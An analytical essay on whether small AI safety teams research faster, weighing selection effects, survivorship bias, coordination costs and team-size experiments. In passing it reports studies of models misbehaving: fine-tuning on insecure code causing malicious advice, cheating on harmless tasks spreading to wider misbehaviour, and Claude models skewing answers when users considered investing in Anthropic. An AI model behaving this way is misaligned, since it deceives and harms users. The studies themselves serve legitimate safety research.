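# Do small AI safety teams work faster? Selection effects and survivorship bias in the evidence

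## The claim that small safety teams work faster, and what could explain it

AI safety research is technical work to keep AI systems from causing large unintended harm. Researchers do it at the big AI companies, in university groups, and at a few government institutes and several dozen non-profits and start-ups. Many of these groups have only three or four people and one line of work. A common view in the field is that small groups produce research faster than big ones, and that their size is the reason. Here, a small team is a research group of about five or fewer full-time people, and speed is measured by the calendar time from starting a project to having a usable result.

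People who hold this view rarely state it so simply. When Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, and two cofounders started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, they pledged "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" (Fortune, 2024). The company described its staff as a "lean, cracked team of the world's best engineers and researchers" ("cracked" is slang for extremely good). Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument about AI research in general, not safety, on a July 2025 earnings call, where he said he had become more convinced that "small talent-dense teams" are the best set-up for frontier research (Meta, 2025). He said that hundreds or thousands of people can usefully work on Instagram or the ad system because nobody there needs the whole system in mind, but that research on superintelligence needs the smallest group that can hold all of it in their heads.

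Of the two, only Zuckerberg explains why a small team would be faster. But both statements describe teams that are talented as well as small ("lean" and "the world's best" in one, "small" and "talent-dense" in the other). If such a team works fast, its size may have little to do with it, and neither statement compares it with a larger team of equally good people.

The view owes much of its appeal to a run of results from very small groups, above all Truthful AI, a Berkeley non-profit with three full-time staff as of September 2025. *Emergent Misalignment* (Evans, 2025), published that February, reported the best-known result. The team trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's stronger models, further on code with undisclosed security holes, and the model began to give malicious advice and praise Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. Evans is the group's director, and by September 2025 Evans's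 website listed three more papers: one on models passing traits to other models through hidden signals in training data, one on monitoring and controlling a model's character traits, and one on how learning to cheat at harmless tasks leads to wider misbehaviour.

Two further projects came up in an interview that Qureshi (2026) recorded in summer 2026 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. "Activation oracles", from 2025, are language models that researchers train to describe in words what is going on inside a model. Evans called the first results mixed because the oracles sometimes made things up. The 2026 project, "value leakage", found that Claude models gave a lower probability of the AI bubble bursting when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude. Mentioning an investment in Google or OpenAI had no such effect.

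A list of papers shows when projects ended but not when they began, so six projects in about a year and a half, which looks quick for three people, could have been six short projects or six long ones that overlapped. More than three people were probably involved, too. MATS's *Owain Evans* credits him with mentoring more than thirty junior researchers through MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, and similar schemes.

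### Three different claims

"Small teams are faster" can mean that they take less calendar time, that they get more done per person, or that their work is more original. A team can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose a team of three finishes a project in eight months and a team of twelve finishes an equivalent one in four. The large team was twice as fast, but it spent 48 person-months where the small team spent 24. The small team therefore had twice the output per person, meaning results of a stated kind divided by the person-months of full-time work spent on them. Calendar time matters more to somebody who needs a safeguard before the next model comes out, while output per person matters more to a funder with a fixed budget and no deadline.

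Explicit claims about calendar time are less common than one might expect, and some are not about team size. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes safety research moving out of universities to AI companies and to non-profits that are better resourced and "can move faster". This compares kinds of institution. Many university safety groups have three to five people, while METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had about thirty in 2025. Funding also differs, as the article notes. If non-profits do move faster than universities, that is not evidence that small groups move faster than large ones, and may be evidence of the opposite.

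The originality claim comes mostly from research on science as a whole. Lingfei Wu, who studies scientific teams, wrote in *Small Teams Think Deep* that small teams ask questions and "create new directions", while large teams "chase hotspots" and stabilise established ideas. Emergent misalignment fits this pattern fairly well. Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory that had predicted the finding, and that people in a small survey who were asked to guess the result did not expect it. Arb Research, a consultancy that reviews the field every year, called emergent misalignment a new agenda that "quickly led to a stream of exciting work".

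Large organisations did some of the follow-up work. OpenAI and Anthropic both reproduced the effect in models that reason step by step before answering, and Anthropic did so in a set-up close to its real training process. So a small team started this line of research and large ones developed it, much as Wu would expect. However, access to tools may explain part of the pattern. Evans said some of the follow-up questions are harder for his team to study because it lacks the tools that frontier companies use in the later stages of training. A group of any size without those tools has a reason to look for surprising effects that cheap experiments can show. The originality of a finding also doesn't show that it was produced quickly.

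### How large the teams are

The best available picture of team sizes is a census of technical AI safety organisations from September 2025. It has 70 entries and gives a total of 645 full-time staff. Sorting the entries by size gives this:

| Full-time staff | Entries | Share of entries | Staff | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 39 | 56% | 133 | 20% |
| 6 to 29 | 26 | 37% | 325 | 50% |
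| 30 or more | 5 | 7% | 191 | 29% |

The median entry has five people. The fitted growth rates are 24% a year for the number of organisations and 21% for total staff, which implies that the average organisation has been getting slightly smaller.

The staff numbers are rough. The rows add up to 649, not 645. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40, and the entry with 40 is one of the five largest. MATS and Constellation are included, although MATS is a training programme and Constellation mainly provides shared offices. The table's compiler used an AI search tool to find organisations and estimated their staff from their websites. The table mostly leaves out people who do the same kind of research without calling it AI safety.

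A bigger difficulty in comparing small teams with large ones is that the census counts organisations, which can contain several teams. It gives OpenAI one row with 15 people, but Arb Research lists several safety teams there, including Alignment, Preparedness and Safety Systems, the last with its own subgroups. Three people working closely together inside OpenAI would therefore count as part of a large organisation, even if they worked exactly as three people at a non-profit do. The totals for the big companies also depend heavily on who counts as a safety researcher. Arb put the number of people who adjust models' behaviour after their initial training, across most labs, at more than 500 "in some sense". That figure covers only one line of work but is close to the census total for the whole field.

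Even so, the table matters for how people read success stories. Suppose groups of five or fewer produced half of a year's striking results. That would be slightly below their 56% share of organisations, but nearly two and a half times their share of staff, which is about 20%. The same record can look unremarkable or very impressive depending on the comparison, and people who cite examples of small teams doing well seldom say which one they are using.

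### The size effect and the selection effect

Even if good data on every team showed that small ones get results sooner, size might not be the cause. Statisticians approach such questions with potential outcomes, the results that the same unit would have under different conditions.

Take one team and one problem. Let Y(small) be what the team would produce with, say, four members, and Y(large) what it would produce with twenty, where the added members are as able as the original ones and the problem stays the same. The size effect is the difference between the two: the change in the team's results that would follow from changing only its number of members. Nobody can observe it directly, because each team has only one size at a time. What people observe is the average result of the teams that are small, written E[Y(small) | small], and the average result of the teams that are large, written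 E[Y(large) | large]. Adding and subtracting E[Y(large) | small] splits the gap between them in two:

E[Y(small) | small] − E[Y(large) | large]

= E[Y(small) − Y(large) | small]

+ ( E[Y(large) | small] − E[Y(large) | large] )

The first term on the right is the average effect of size among the teams that are small, meaning how much better they do than they would have done with twenty members. The term in brackets compares today's small teams with today's large teams as if all of them were large. Since size is the same on both sides of that comparison, any difference must come from something else, such as the people or the problems. This is the selection effect, a difference between groups that comes from who or what entered them rather than from what the groups did.

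As a hypothetical example, suppose small teams succeed on 60% of their projects and large teams on 40%, where success means a usable result within twelve months. Suppose also that the people in the small teams would have succeeded 55% of the time if they had worked on the same problems in groups of twenty. The size effect is then 60 − 55 = 5 percentage points, and the selection effect is 55 − 40 = 15. Selection therefore accounts for three quarters of the gap, even though both observed success rates are correct.

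The size effect in this formula is an average over teams that are already small. The head of a forty-person group wondering whether to break it up needs the average for large teams, which could differ because the forty may be working on a problem that doesn't suit four people.

Selection into small groups certainly happens, but whether it favours the most able people is less clear than the phrase "talent-dense" suggests. Marius Hobbhahn (2023), in *There should be more AI safety orgs*, wrote that independent research, the smallest team possible, has a "huge selection bias", because almost nobody with a family or existing work experience will take the risk. That selects for people who can risk failing, who may or may not be the most able. Training programmes select differently. Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote in the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders* that the programme accepted 33%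 of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. A small group that finds its collaborators there gets people who have already passed a competitive selection, but a group of thirty recruiting there would get the same people.

### When only some teams are visible

The formula assumes that every team is in the data. But people hear about teams because they published something, and a three-person group that spent a year on a dead end may publish nothing. Survivorship bias is the error of judging a kind of team by its visible successes when its failures are missing from the record. Avoiding it requires a full list of attempts, including the failed ones, to count the successes against. The 2025 census doesn't provide that list, because it covers organisations rather than projects and marks only three organisations as closed.

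In the same made-up example, suppose small teams run 100 projects and large teams run another 100. Outsiders hear about every success, 60 from small teams and 40 from large ones. They hear about a quarter of the 40 small-team failures, which is 10, and three quarters of the 60 large-team failures, which is 45, because a large organisation still exists afterwards and somebody there can talk about what went wrong. The visible success rate is 60 out of 70 (86%) for small teams and 40 out of 85 (47%) for large ones. The gap has grown from 20 points to 39, while the effect of team size is still 5 points.

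The visible gap in success rates between small and large teams equals the true gap, plus the number of points that missing failures add to the small teams' rate, minus the number they add to the large teams' rate. If missing failures raised both rates by the same number of points, the gap would stay the same. It becomes misleading when one kind of team's failures are easier to miss than the other's.

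### Confounders and mediators

One remedy for selection is to compare small and large teams that are alike in other respects, especially in any confounders, which are factors that influence both team size and results and so can create a false link between them. The newness of a problem is probably one. A new research area has few people in it, so its teams tend to be small, and it may also have easy findings that nobody has picked up yet. Emergent misalignment was an early finding in such an area. If new areas do have easier findings, small teams would look fast even if size made no difference, so a fair comparison has to hold the newness of the problem fixed.

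A mediator is something that team size changes and that in turn changes results. The standard example is time spent on coordination. Members of larger teams usually spend more time in meetings and waiting for one another, which leaves less time for research. If small teams are faster for this reason, their size is the cause. Comparing only small and large teams that spend equally long in meetings would leave out this part of the effect of size and so underestimate the total.

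Some factors, such as computing power, can be either mediators or confounders. On the same earnings call, Zuckerberg said that Meta wanted its researchers to have more computing power per person. If a lab divides a fixed number of chips among its researchers, a smaller team gets more chips per person because it is smaller, and computing power is a mediator. If the lab puts its best people in a small team and gives them extra chips because they are the best, they would have had those chips in a team of any size, and computing power is a confounder. An analyst who sees only headcounts, chips and results cannot tell these cases apart, and has to find out how the lab decided to allocate the chips.

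## How team size itself can change the speed of research

Much of research consists of steps that have to happen in order. A team runs an experiment, looks at the result, and only then can choose the next experiment. The best argument that team size itself affects speed is that these choices usually take longer when more people have a say in them.

Suppose a project needs thirty experiments, run one after another (the figures are invented). A team of four takes two days to run each experiment and half a day to agree on the next, so it finishes in 75 working days. A team of twelve divides the work and runs each experiment in one day, but takes two days to agree on the next, so it finishes in 90. The larger team runs experiments twice as fast but finishes later because it spends more time reaching agreement, and hiring more people wouldn't shorten that time.

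### Coordination, training and consent

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's operating system OS/360 in the 1960s, gave the classic account of coordination overhead, the time and effort people spend fitting their work together, in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). If everyone on a team of n people has to coordinate with everyone else, n(n−1)/2 pairs have to stay in touch. Four people make 6 pairs, twelve make 66, and forty make 780, so growing from four people to forty multiplies the number of pairs by 130.

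To see what this does to speed, suppose that each pair needs half an hour a week and that everybody works forty hours:

| People | Pairs | Weekly hours each person spends coordinating | Research hours left per person | Research hours for the whole team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 38.5 | 154 |
| 12 | 66 | 5.5 | 34.5 | 414 |
| 40 | 780 | 19.5 | 20.5 | 820 |

Research time per person falls by nearly half as a team grows from four people to forty, but the forty still do more than five times as much research a week. At this rate the total stops growing at forty people, and a forty-second person would make the team slower. For twelve people to do no more research in a week than four, each pair would have to spend about two hours and forty minutes a week coordinating, which would take up 29 of each person's 40 hours. Coordination therefore easily lowers output per person, but if the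 work can be shared out, it takes far more coordination to make a larger team slower in calendar time. Where the steps have to follow one another, as in the thirty experiments, much smaller delays are enough to make the larger team slower.

Large organisations also avoid having every pair of people talk. If forty people work in ten groups of four, each led by one of its members, there are 60 pairs within the groups and 45 among the leaders, or 105 in total instead of 780. But a finding then has to pass through two leaders to reach another group, and they may not see why it matters.

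Training is the other cost that Brooks described. In his example, three people have four months to finish a project, but the first month's work takes them two months. Nine person-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends a month training them, which leaves two people working. After the third month, the five people have one month to do seven person-months of work, so they will miss the deadline. Brooks concluded that they would be just as late as if nobody had joined. His general rule, now known as Brooks's law, is "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

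The arithmetic so far doesn't quite support that. The original three would have finished after five months, and five people with seven person-months of work left would finish after about 4.4. The two dates would be equal only if redividing the work and extra testing added another three person-months. Brooks expected this kind of extra work but didn't estimate how much, and he introduced the law with the words "Oversimplifying outrageously". The law also concerns people who join partway through a project, so a lab that is always hiring faces this delay repeatedly, while a team that has had twelve members since the first day avoids it.

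Larger teams can also take longer to agree on a plan. If each member independently has a 90% chance of accepting a plan at first hearing, everyone accepts it 66% of the time in a team of four, 28% in a team of twelve and 1.5% in a team of forty. Few large teams insist on unanimity, so the real difference is smaller. Discussion may also get worse as teams grow. *If You Want Creative Solutions, Keep Your Team Small*, a Scientific American opinion piece that draws on social psychology, argues that one or two members of a large team do most of the talking, and that teams tend to discuss what everybody already knows instead of what only one person knows.

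In these cases, having more people make decisions slows a team down, but a team can add workers without adding decision-makers. Brooks liked Harlan Mills's proposal for a ten-person team organised like a surgical team, in which one programmer designs and writes the whole program and the others test, edit, build tools and handle the administration. A research group run this way would count as large but might choose its next experiment as fast as one person can.

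### Process loss and the Ringelmann effect

The psychologist Ivan Steiner put all such costs into one formula:

actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss

A team's potential productivity is what its members could produce if they combined their abilities perfectly. Process loss is the part of that output they fail to produce because, when working as a group, they coordinate poorly or try less hard.

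The fall in each person's output as a group grows is called the Ringelmann effect, after Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who asked men to pull on a rope alone and in groups. Latane, Williams and Harkins (1979) give his figures in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*. One man alone pulled 63 kilograms on average, so three men could potentially pull 189 kilograms and eight could pull 504. The groups actually pulled 160 and 248 kilograms, which is 85% and 49% of their potential. The total still rose with group size, so eight men could have moved some loads that three could not.

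Steiner attributed the process loss to coordination, and the measurements fit that explanation well. The loss was 29 kilograms for three men, who form 3 pairs, and 256 kilograms for eight men, who form 28 pairs. In both groups, that is between nine and ten kilograms per pair.

Ingham, Levinger and colleagues tested this explanation in *The Ringelmann Effect* (1974). They first repeated the rope-pulling with 17 groups of six male students. Pairs pulled at 91% of their potential, threes at 82% and sixes at 78%. The researchers then blindfolded 36 students and had each one pull alone while believing that up to five others were pulling behind them. The others were assistants who only swayed the rope slightly and made sounds of effort. Since nobody else was pulling, any drop had to come from lost motivation rather than poor coordination. The students pulled at 85% of their solo strength when they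 believed that two others were helping, and at 86% when they believed that five were.

In a group of six, about 14 of the 22 percentage points lost seem to have come from people trying less hard, although the two studies differed slightly in procedure. One explanation that Ingham and colleagues offered is that nobody could measure an individual's pull in a group, so students could ease off unnoticed. Latane and colleagues pointed out that students may also have made a special effort when they pulled alone, because those who weren't pulling stood and watched, so a lone puller had the largest audience. In their own first experiment, students clapped and cheered as loudly as they could, and groups of two, four and six reached 71%, 51% and 40% of their potential. Part of that loss was probably physical, since sound waves partly cancel each other out.

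The rope-pulling results support the case for small teams less than they appear to. Ingham and colleagues found that nearly all of the loss had occurred by the third person, and adding a fourth, fifth and sixth made no significant difference. This fits poorly with the claim in Scientific American that process losses "accumulate exponentially" as teams grow. If effort in research followed the same curve, a team of four would already suffer most of the loss. Research also leaves more evidence of who did what than rope-pulling does, so low effort should be harder to hide.

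### What a larger team gains

Potential productivity also grows with the team, and Steiner's formula doesn't specify whether it grows faster than process losses. The simplest gain is parallel work. If a safety test needs two hundred separate tasks, twelve people can write them sooner than four can. Larger teams can also include specialists, so that someone who has trained models for years does the training and nobody else has to learn how. And they have more people to check for mistakes, which can save months of work in the wrong direction when someone catches an error in an early experiment.

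Brooks is usually quoted in support of small teams, but he also showed that they can be too slow for a large project. OS/360 took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966, with more than 1,000 people at the peak. He imagined ten excellent people doing the job instead, and generously assumed that each was seven times as productive because of ability and another seven times because they had fewer people to talk to. Even with 49 times the output per person, they would have needed 5,000 / (10 × 7 × 7), or about ten years, which is years longer than the actual project took.

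### Experiments that vary the size of the group

Several experiments have tested which effect is larger by assigning people at random. Of these, *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (Mao, Mason and colleagues, 2016) covered the widest range of team sizes. The researchers recruited 258 online workers and randomly put them into 47 teams of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Each team had one hour to go through 1,567 tweets about a typhoon that hit the Philippines in 2012 and build a map of the damage. A worker's pay depended on the team's result and on how long the worker was active. The researchers scored each map from 0 to 1, combining the share of its reports that were correct with the share of 49 confirmed events that it included.

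Larger teams made better maps in the same hour. Many of their members complained afterwards that there were too many people to coordinate and that smaller teams would have done better, but smaller teams scored lower. Output per person seemed to decline with team size, though the curvature in the results was not statistically significant. People in the largest teams put in about 30% less effort than people working alone. They also spent a smaller share of their time classifying events and a larger share on the easier task of removing irrelevant tweets.

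To test whether working together was worth these losses, Mao and colleagues built artificial teams by pooling the reports of people who had worked alone. At small sizes the artificial teams generally beat the real ones. At 16 or more the real teams did clearly better, with an average score of 0.535 against 0.348. The pooled reports covered more of the real events, but they also contained everybody's mistakes, which members of a real team could correct. The comparison is a little unfair to the people who worked alone, because nobody edited their pooled reports and a single editor might have removed many of the errors. It also rests on only eight large teams. Still, it weakens the case that small teams are the best size, because on this task teams of two or four had the losses of working together and gained little from it.

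The benefit of working in a group may depend on how complex the task is. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) had individuals and groups assign students to rooms. The students valued the rooms differently, and the assignments had to follow rules, such as keeping two particular students out of the same room or neighbouring ones. The researchers could make the task more complex without changing its nature by adding students, rooms and rules. On complex versions, but not simple ones, groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient one. According to CSSLab's *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform*, a summary by one author's research group, the quality of the groups' solutions fell as complexity rose, but their gain in speed more than made up for it. However, a group that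 only matches the fastest individual produces less per person.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Better together?* (2026) also used a room assignment task but found the opposite pattern, with groups doing better than individuals on the simple version. An earlier experiment, *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration* (2020), compared pairs with individuals on classification work for a citizen-science project. It found that the effort of coordinating could outweigh the benefit of working together, even on complex tasks.

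A much larger experiment suggests that the results disagree because the tasks differ. Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Task Space*, randomly assigned 1,231 people to work alone, in threes or in sixes, and gave them a selection from 20 tasks at three levels of complexity. They compared each group with the same number of people who had worked separately. Groups beat a randomly chosen individual in 93% of the conditions but beat the best individual in only 26%. Depending on the task, groups ranged from three times worse than the best individual to 60% better. Complexity helped groups at room assignment, as Almaatouq and colleagues had found, but hurt them at a game of whac-a-mole.

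Groups did best on tasks that split into separate parts and where members could easily check whether an answer was right. They did badly where nobody could be sure which answer was good. Making words out of letters and writing advertisements both take some creativity, but groups had a clear advantage only at making words, where anybody can check an answer. People can argue about an advertisement for a long time. Hu told Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school magazine, that pooling different views on an ambiguous problem is "very inefficient and can ultimately lead to conflict". The explanation is less certain than the result, because the researchers assigned people to tasks at random but could not vary one feature of a task while keeping the others fixed.

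If this carries over to safety research, the best team size would change during a project. A small group might be faster at deciding which odd behaviour of a model deserves six months of work, since that resembles the advertisement task, while a large group might be faster at running an agreed set of tests on twenty models, which is closer to making words.

Even when groups do better than individuals, their advantage depends on how output is measured. When groups thought up ways to sort foods into categories, they produced on average 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual in the time available. But three people would have had to produce three times as many to match the best individual's output per person.

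### What random assignment rules out, and what an hour leaves out

Random assignment deals with the selection effect because ability and diligence don't influence who works in a group of two and who works in a group of thirty-two. Any remaining imbalance is due to chance and shrinks as the number of teams grows. Everyone in these experiments also worked on the same problems, so small teams couldn't look fast by choosing easier ones. The researchers knew about every team, including those that did badly. In the typhoon experiment, 22 of the original 280 participants dropped out, at rates that did not differ significantly between team sizes.

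Randomly assigning team sizes doesn't fully protect that experiment from selection effects. Some workers arrived late or stopped working, so Mao and colleagues compared teams by the hours their members actually worked, which the members partly controlled, rather than by assigned size.

A larger difficulty is that research takes months, and the people who do it usually know each other. Hu and colleagues note that laboratory tasks are short, self-contained and need minimal training, whereas teams in organisations do specialised work inside long projects. Some of these differences probably make large teams look worse in short experiments than they are. An hour is too short for members to discover who is good at what. Real crisis-mapping volunteers began as one undifferentiated team and developed specialised ones over time, and Mao and colleagues expected larger gains from teamwork in longer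 experiments with experienced people. Ingham and colleagues similarly wondered whether a rowing crew that had trained together would lose less pulling power on a rope than students who had just met.

In other respects, short experiments make large teams look better. Nobody in a one-hour experiment has to train a replacement for a colleague who left, or wait a week for a meeting. More importantly, the experimenter has already chosen the problem and decided what counts as a solution, and small teams are supposed to make those decisions faster. A trial among safety researchers could include these decisions. Citation studies cover real projects that involve them, but the researchers in those projects were free to choose their teams.

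## Who joins small teams: sorting by ability

AI safety researchers choose between jobs, founders choose colleagues, and funders decide which groups can exist. Because these choices aren't random, they can fill small teams with unusually able people.

Researchers with a good record can raise money on their own. In late 2021 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supported individual researchers, recommended that a private donor give John Wentworth $50,000 for six months of general research. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues wrote in their report on that round that his experience made them comfortable with such an open-ended plan. The managers also gave $90,000 to an unnamed person with "a strong track record in AI alignment" to work alone for six months. But the same round paid for beginners, including a recent physics graduate who got $4,800, so working outside a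 big organisation is not by itself a sign of ability.

Founders can be choosier when they need few people. They can fill three positions with the best people they have worked with, but would soon have to hire strangers to fill forty. Owain Evans of Truthful AI can choose from the many junior researchers he has mentored. In 2025 he also invited anyone who wanted to join the team to apply for the Astra Fellowship, a paid six-month placement, and expected to offer some fellows full-time jobs. He would learn far more about a candidate in those six months than in an interview.

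### The Roy model

In 1951 the economist A. D. Roy described what happens when people sort themselves in this way. The usual version has two occupations, hunting and fishing. *Roy Model Simple Case*, a set of lecture notes from Duke University, gives the essential assumption that everyone has some skill at both but can use only one, so they pick whichever they expect to pay them more. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the wage gap between hunters and fishermen therefore reflects partly a real difference in what the occupations pay and partly which people went into each. These two parts correspond to the size effect and the selection effect.

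Researchers' rewards include freedom, credit and computing power as well as money. Suppose that ability follows a normal bell curve, so about one researcher in six is more than one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above average. A large lab offers a package worth 90 points to a researcher of average ability, plus 40 points for each standard deviation above average. A small team offers 100 points plus 20 per standard deviation. Everyone more than half a standard deviation above average prefers the lab, so the mean ability is 1.14 standard deviations above average at the lab and 0.51 below average on the small team. If the lab and the small team swapped offers, the abler researchers would join the small team instead. The model therefore predicts sorting by ability, but the direction depends on where rewards rise faster with ability.

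People also differ in what they are good at. Someone who picks experiments well but works badly in meetings may thrive in a team of three, while a specialist in training very large models may need a large lab. If researchers choose the setting that suits them, moving members of small teams into large labs would lower their output, even if a randomly chosen researcher would do equally well in either. Author fixed effects, which compare each researcher only with themselves across teams of different sizes, can remove lasting differences in general ability but not this kind of fit.

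### Hiring 4 people or 40 from 100 candidates

Suppose a team of four and a team of forty each recruit from the same 100 candidates, whose ability is normally distributed. Both teams can rank the candidates perfectly, and each hires the best ones as if the other team did not exist. On average, the best of 100 candidates is 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the next three are at 2.15, 1.95 and 1.80, so the best four average 2.10. The best forty average 0.96. The average member of the small team is therefore 1.14 standard deviations more able than the average member of the large one, even though team size has no effect on anyone's work in this example.

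This gap comes from the number of candidates per job. A lab that attracts 1,000 candidates and hires the best 40 gets people who average 2.15, slightly above the small team's four. If ten teams of four hire the best 40 of the original 100 between them, their members average 0.96, the same as in a single team of 40. One small team might therefore have better people than one large team, but this does not imply that small teams in general do.

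Employers also misjudge candidates. If their ranking of candidates has a correlation of 0.5 with true ability, both averages halve, to 1.05 and 0.48, and the gap shrinks from 1.14 to 0.57. Written applications may predict ability about that well. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared the applications of people admitted to the MATS training programme with their mentors' later ratings. In three cohorts, the applications accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings, and 25% corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. According to MATS (2026), applicants who scored well on a coding test, one of the measures, were more likely to get in, but among those admitted the score had almost no relation to the mentors' ratings.

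Those figures probably understate how well an employer could use applications to judge the whole pool, because MATS had already turned away most of the weak candidates, and differences among fairly good people are harder to predict. But each cohort's analysis fitted several measures to fewer than seventy people, which tends to make the fit look better than it is. A founder who has worked with a candidate for six months should do better than either, so the gap for a team hired that way could be closer to 1.14 than to 0.57.

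### When a few people produce most of the results

A standard deviation of ability may raise output much more in research than in other work. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley suggested that this is because the abilities needed to publish a paper multiply. A scientist has to find a good problem, work on it well, recognise a result and write it up, among other things. Somebody who is 50% better than a colleague at each of eight such things would be about 25 times as productive. Output then has a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning a few people produce many times as much as a typical person.

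The table applies this to the same 100 candidates, again with perfect ranking. One unit is the output of a candidate of average ability.

| What one more standard deviation of ability does | Average output of the best 4 | Average output of the best 40 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.3 units | 1.63 | 1.29 | 1.3 |
| Doubles output | 4.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Triples output | 11.3 | 3.7 | 3.1 |

In the last row, the average member of the small team gets three times as much done as the average member of the large one, even though team size still has no effect on productivity. The large team consists of the best forty people, including the small team's four, who produce nearly a third of the large team's output. A manager who saw only the averages might conclude that the large team had slowed its people down, when its average is lower because it also hired 36 less productive people.

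The advantage is also in output per person, not calendar time. In the last row, the forty produce about 146 units in total and the four about 45, so the forty would finish first on any project they could divide up. Sorting can make a small team faster in calendar time if the pace depends on one or two people's judgement and the small team has hired those people away from the large one.

There is only thin evidence of heavy tails in AI safety. Looking back on its summer 2023 programme, MATS thought it plausible that the top one to five scholars were responsible for most of its impact, but no one had measured that impact yet. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that in one of the older cohorts, 12 of 26 people had no recorded publication and the median was one paper, yet the mean number of citations was 42. Output was clearly uneven, but these summary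 figures do not show how much more the top few produced than the rest.

### Evidence that small groups get the most able people

Hiring in AI safety is selective. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across the field. Senior people who could supervise others were so scarce that organisations often could not take on juniors even when they had the money. They looked instead for people who could contribute at once with little supervision. They trusted direct experience of working with a candidate more than interviews, credentials or publications, though a recommendation from a respected colleague could substitute for it. MATS describes its findings as impressions, not measurements, and it has an interest in its conclusion that fellowships like its own are a crucial source of recruits.

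The interviews covered big companies and government bodies as well as non-profits, and MATS reported that they generally hired carefully. If everybody does, careful hiring gives small teams no advantage over large ones. But there are reasons to think small teams are choosier. If one member of a team of three spends half the week supervising a beginner, the team loses a sixth of its working time, whereas a team of forty loses about 1%. MATS also found that headcount rules stopped some larger organisations from hiring when they clearly had room to grow, which would leave good candidates for others.

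Fellowships and funders also screen people, some much more strictly than others. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 126 (5.7%) got offers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of the field's hiring needs, put the acceptance rates of many fellowships below 3%. Astral Codex Ten's grant programme, which is not specifically about AI safety, funded 42 of 654 applications (6.4%), according to *ACX Grants Results 2025*. The Long-Term Future Fund was far less strict in late 2021, when it accepted 54% of the applications it did not reject at first glance.

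A low acceptance rate is weak evidence of high ability, because it also falls when more unsuitable people apply. The ACX programme turned down some good ideas because it lacked money or had conflicts of interest. At MATS the rate fell steeply between 2022 and 2025. In the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote that mentor ratings and other measures of technical ability had consistently risen, while a critic thought that the typical participant had got worse with each recent cohort. In the later analysis by MATS, average mentor ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, which supports neither view, although mentors may have judged each fellow against others of the same year.

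Funders' screening may be getting looser. EA Funds is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a fund described as "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure". The organisers expect a lot of new money and too few organisations to use it. If they are right, groups that start in the next few years will have faced looser screening than earlier ones, and any advantage that small teams owe to strict funders should shrink.

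The founders of well-known small groups tend to have strong records. According to his own biography, Evans earned a PhD at MIT and worked on AI alignment at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and also worked at Ought, a non-profit. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center (four staff in the 2025 census), came from OpenAI, according to Transformer. Both men would probably have done good research in a group of any size.

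Well-known groups are a poor sample because a group led by a beginner is less likely to become well known. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no systematic data on founders and leaders. It cites a MATS figure that 10% of the programme's pre-2025 alumni founded AI safety organisations, but those founders had all passed a screen. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, runs Apollo Research and told MATS that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the programme. The census counted 19 staff at Apollo, so it no longer counts as a small team. Groups that do well often raise money and hire, which takes some of the most able founders out of the small-team category and lowers the average ability of those who remain.

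### Evidence that large labs attract them instead

Large companies can offer pay and computing power that a group of four cannot. Fortune (2024) reported that pay packages for experienced AI researchers and engineers ran as high as $10 million, and that companies such as Meta could give them thousands of the specialised chips needed to train models. These offers went to AI researchers in general, but many safety researchers have the same skills.

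Some of the people who care most about safety move to another large company, though one might expect them to turn such offers down. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that it put "shiny products" ahead of safety, and went to Anthropic to do much the same job. Fortune (2025) wrote that Anthropic's commitment to safety seemed to have attracted other leading engineers too. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI the same year, started a small company instead. Nobody seems to have counted how many people take each path.

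Labs have trouble both hiring and keeping people, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Lilian Weng, for example, announced in the summer of 2026 that she was leaving Thinking Machines Lab, which she had co-founded. Departures like this could supply small teams with excellent researchers. But Axios describes companies that all hire from the same small pool, so many people who leave one lab may join another.

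A large lab, like Evans, can watch people work before hiring them. Anthropic's fellowship gives participants four months of work with its researchers and about $15,000 a month for computing. Anthropic says that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025 and that over 35% of those in past cohorts then joined the company full-time. If that share held for all 200, about 70 people would have joined, more than half of the 133 people the 2025 census counted in all groups of five or fewer.

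Small teams and labs sometimes share people. Anthropic's list of its fellows' projects includes Evans's research on models passing traits to one another. So at least some of the work that people associate with a tiny non-profit involved researchers whom a large company had selected and paid.

Status may draw people in the same direction. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argued that research jobs bring more pay and prestige than founding an organisation, and a commenter added that machine-learning jobs in industry are among the best-paid and most prestigious in the world. Kidd's point concerns founders, and able people who prefer research to running an organisation could still join someone else's small team. The commenter's point bears more directly on where able people go, but it is one person's opinion.

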